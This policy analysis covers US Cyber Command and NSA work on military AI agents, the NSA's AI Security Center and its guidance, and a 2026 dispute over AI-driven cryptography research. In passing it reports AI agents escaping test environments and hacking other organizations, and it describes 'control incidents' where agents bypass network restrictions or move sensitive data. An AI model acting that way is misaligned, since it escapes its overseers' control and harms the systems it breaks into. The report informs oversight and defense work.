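Offensive cyber operations have their own approval process under NSPM-13, a presidential memorandum from Trump's first term. Hartman told Rounds that the process had increased the command's ability to carry out operations tenfold. Neither man discussed whether the officials who approve an operation also limit what AI may do during it.

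The command's budget plans call for AI that can counter adversaries "at machine speed". That makes human control harder to maintain, because a person who must approve each step will slow the response. The delay may matter little in a long spying campaign, such as the 2025 one in which people reviewed Claude's work for minutes at a time, but defenders trying to stop an intruder from destroying data might not have minutes to spare.

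Sutton proposed automating "lower risk" work and keeping people for tasks that need specialized skill. She also called for "appropriate safeguards", but did not say what would make a task low-risk. For example, a tool that blocks suspicious connections might seem safe but could cut off a unit in combat.

Eubank gave the most concrete account of current practice. His staff meet daily to set limits on their AI agents and to decide whether a person or an agent should be responsible for each risk. As of August 2026, he said, people were responsible for every risk, and the command had "not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf". He spoke after AI companies had disclosed that some of their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other organizations.

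His assurance covered only the Army's agents and only the situation that day. He described the agents mainly as searching American military networks. AFCEA reported him saying that risk was limiting the speed and scale at which the Army could use agents. Officials wanted Task Force Lexington to help solve that problem.

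## Protecting AI systems and the NSA's AI Security Center

In his Senate statement, Haugh said that advantage in data and models depends partly on "denying the same to adversaries", but he did not say how the United States would do that. The AI roadmap's aim of "countering AI threats" was just as vague.

Denial could mean stopping foreign spies from stealing American models, or breaking into a rival's computers and damaging the models there, which would be work for Cyber Command's offensive teams. In speeches later in 2024, Haugh talked about protecting American AI, and much of that job belonged to the NSA.

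### Two lenses

At the TechNet Cyber conference in Baltimore in June 2024, Haugh said Cyber Command and the NSA had "two lenses" for AI: "cybersecurity for AI and AI for cybersecurity", according to AFCEA's *U.S. Cyber Command Leans on the Artificial Intelligence Security Center*.

Cybersecurity for AI means keeping models, their data and the computers that run them safe from theft and tampering. For example, a company might keep a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, in an isolated vault that no employee can open alone. AI for cybersecurity means using AI to defend computer systems in general. For instance, Haugh had said at Vanderbilt University in April that Cyber Command was using AI to find and close weaknesses in the Defense Department's networks.

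Some AI models are useful for defense but also need protection, because the better a model is at defense, the more damage its theft could do. One is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic first offered to companies for testing their defenses. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, published in July 2026, says the model can find software flaws and exploit them by itself. A spy who stole its weights could use it to attack American systems.

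Neither lens covers using AI to attack, although Congress had told the roadmap's authors to include offensive operations.

### Origin and purpose of the center

Nakasone, then the head of both organizations, announced the AI Security Center at the National Press Club on September 28, 2023. Matishak reported in *NSA is creating a hub for AI security, Nakasone says* that the NSA had just finished a study of its future use of AI, which found a "clear need" to focus on AI security. Government agencies and defense companies were building AI into military systems, and Nakasone expected adversaries to begin looking for weaknesses in that AI. The center would bring together the NSA's existing AI security work.

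Nakasone defined AI security as protecting systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing", according to Defense One's *NSA to stand up AI security center*. A system might learn the wrong thing if an attacker corrupts its training data, do the wrong thing if the attacker feeds it deceptive instructions, or reveal the wrong thing by leaking private data in its answers. He also wanted to stop foreign theft of American AI. He said adversaries had stolen American intellectual property for decades and would now try to "co-opt our advances in AI and corrupt our application of it" (Clark, 2023, *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*).

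The NSA put the AI Security Center inside its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with defense companies from an unclassified building outside the agency's gates. That makes it easier to work with engineers who have no security clearance. The AI Security Center mainly serves the owners of the sensitive government systems that the NSA secures (national security systems) and the companies that supply the military (the defense industrial base). Nakasone also promised to help industry understand threats to its intellectual property, and to work with national laboratories, universities and some foreign partners.

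The center's authority comes from the NSA's existing duties. The agency is the federal manager for national security systems, and Haugh said at Vanderbilt that Congress and the president had given it several powers to protect those systems and the defense industrial base. These duties give the NSA a clear reason to advise a missile manufacturer, but they apply less obviously to a commercial AI company, even one whose models foreign governments most want to steal.

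Nakasone did not say who would lead the center, how large it would become or when it would be fully operational.

### What Haugh said about it in 2024

Haugh did not mention the center in either of his written statements to Congress that April, but he may have mentioned it aloud. DefenseScoop reported his remarks on the roadmap and the AI task force at the House cyber hearing, but none on the center. Without printed transcripts, only the video recordings, such as the one DVIDS posted of the Senate hearing, could show whether he did.

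At Vanderbilt on April 17, a week after the Senate hearing, Haugh described an AI roadmap the NSA had drawn up to counter China, separate from Cyber Command's. Its goals were to detect and counter threats, build partnerships with government, industry and universities, and develop and promote good practice. The goals he listed for the AI Security Center in Baltimore that June were almost the same, so the NSA probably pursued them mainly through the center.

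AFCEA reported that Cyber Command was relying on the center "on several fronts", but gave no example of a threat the center had found or stopped. Three months later, the Department of Defense's *AI Security Center Keeps DOD at Cusp of Rapidly Emerging Technology* covered Haugh's appearance at the Billington Cybersecurity Summit in Washington. It described the center as "paying dividends", but also gave no example.

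Haugh told the Billington audience that the NSA could help protect intellectual property and defend models "to ensure that they're being used properly". Ensuring proper use involves more than preventing theft, since the Chinese and Russian hackers who later misused Claude did not need to steal it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is mainly responsible for detecting such customers.

### The 2024 guidance

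The center published its first guidance, *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, on April 15, 2024, five days after the Senate hearing. It wrote the guidance with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance gives particular attention to model weights, because a thief who copies them gets the product of expensive computing, large amounts of data and skilled research.

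The agencies advised organizations to:

- encrypt the weights, store them in an isolated part of the network, and require two people to approve access
- limit what a model's interface returns, so that attackers cannot use its answers to reconstruct private data
- inspect a model from outside in a secure test area before running it on the main network, since it could contain malicious code
- test the model again after any change, and keep an earlier version to return to if something goes wrong
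- hire outside experts to try to break in.

Much of the remaining advice is ordinary computer security, such as installing updates promptly and protecting logins. The agencies also suggested automating the detection of attacks, which could itself use AI. They recommended weighing the risks of automation and keeping a person involved where needed.

None of this advice is binding; the agencies called it "best practices" and told readers to adapt it to their own circumstances. NSA (2024) said the guidance was for owners of national security systems and defense companies that run AI systems built by someone else. It does not apply to organizations that use AI through another company's service, and it refers readers to separate international guidelines for advice on designing and developing AI. Leading AI companies, which have the most valuable models to protect, could still use the advice on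 weights, but the center did not write its first publication for them.

### Changes in 2026

In January 2026, Rep. Bennie Thompson, a Mississippi Democrat, said the NSA and Cyber Command had both lost staff over the previous year, according to Medill on the Hill's *Congress aims for more active cybersecurity policy* (2026). He was talking about each organization as a whole, so his remark does not show whether the AI Security Center had lost staff.

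That September, Rudd began a rapid reorganization of the NSA. He planned to replace its directorates with five "mission centers" for China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence, all to be fully working by January 2027. Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, reported that the future of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center was still unclear. The AI Security Center, which is part of the Collaboration Center, could plausibly end up in either the AI or the cybersecurity mission center.

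The menu on the NSA's website still listed the Artificial Intelligence Security Center in late September, but by October 20 it listed the Super Intelligence Security Center. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the federal government had begun to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", though some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate. So the new name does not by itself indicate a new mission. In early December the website still placed the center under the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, though it may not yet have reflected a reorganization.

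The center's work had moved beyond theft and outside attack. On October 20, the NSA announced joint guidance on "control incidents", in which AI agents take significant actions that their users did not intend. An agent might bypass network restrictions, move sensitive data or break into another system. Nakasone's definition had allowed for this, since it included AI "doing" the wrong thing. The guidance sets out ten practices for preparing for, detecting and recovering from such incidents. It concerns the training and evaluation of models, which makes it more relevant to AI developers than the 2024 advice. The agencies "strongly encourage" organizations to follow it but do not require it.

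The NSA may have more power over AI companies than these voluntary documents suggest. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported that the agency examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and sometimes slows them down. He compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" and wrote that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models. He did not name the models or his sources, or say whether the AI Security Center took part.

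### What a country can keep from its rivals

A model's weights are the easiest part of an AI lead to protect because they are computer files that few people need to copy. Unpublished methods are harder to guard because researchers remember them and can take them to a new employer. Anyone can use a method once a company publishes it, and the company cannot take back copies of weights it has released.

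Good security at American companies also cannot stop other countries from building their own models. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, released the weights of its R1 model for anyone to download.

In April 2023, RAND's president, Jason Matheny, told a Senate subcommittee that he worried about AI being used to develop new cyber and biological weapons. He thought the models would most likely be stolen from the United States or built with American technology, including chips (Matheny (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*). Better security at AI companies would help prevent theft, but stopping a foreign company from training a model on chips it has bought is a matter for export controls.

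Denial is therefore more likely to delay a rival than to stop it. A delay can still be valuable if defenders use it to fix the weaknesses the rival would exploit.

### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

A dispute over cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data and communications private, tested this idea. In July 2026, Anthropic had published two attacks that its researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and its designers withdrew the scheme the next day. The other improved on earlier attacks against a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

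Later findings were more sensitive, and the companies did not publish them. VandeHei said that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. On December 2, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director confirmed that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use. The agencies said the advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat", which does not rule out a limited threat now or a wider one later.

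The next day, The New York Times reported that some weeks earlier the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with the NSA. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, neither the NSA nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied the request as of December 4. VandeHei also reported a request for a pause, and wrote that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work and use it to break encryption. He could not tell whether all the companies had complied.

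In a joint statement on December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic said their researchers had independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the new standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

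Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and co-founder of the encryption company Duality Technologies, opposed slowing the research. She argued that testing cryptography makes it stronger (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She favored disclosing weaknesses carefully, but thought nobody could assume that discoveries would stay inside one country or a few companies.

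The joint statement supports her on that last point. If two companies found weaknesses independently, a third could too, possibly one in China. Guarding the files at OpenAI and Anthropic would not prevent that. A pause would also leave American defenders knowing less about which systems to replace first.

In the HAWK case, open testing let researchers expose a weak scheme before anyone depended on it. That same July, Willison (2026) posted a comment by the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought AI had become good at this work at an ideal time because the world was already replacing its older encryption. His one exception was if AI defeated every mathematical problem that new schemes could rely on.

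The NSA has a stronger case when the encryption is already in use. Publishing a practical attack would immediately help criminals and foreign spies, while banks, hospitals and government agencies could need years to replace their systems. President Trump had ordered in June a faster move to quantum-resistant encryption, and delaying the spread of an attack even briefly would give that work more time. But this is a better reason to keep the details secret, which Goldwasser's call for careful disclosure allows, than to stop looking for weaknesses.

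The NSA also has its own interest, because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. Working closely with a small research team could give the agency early knowledge of weaknesses that it might want to exploit before anyone fixed them. Public reports do not show that the NSA made its request for that reason, but outsiders cannot check how it would balance the two jobs.
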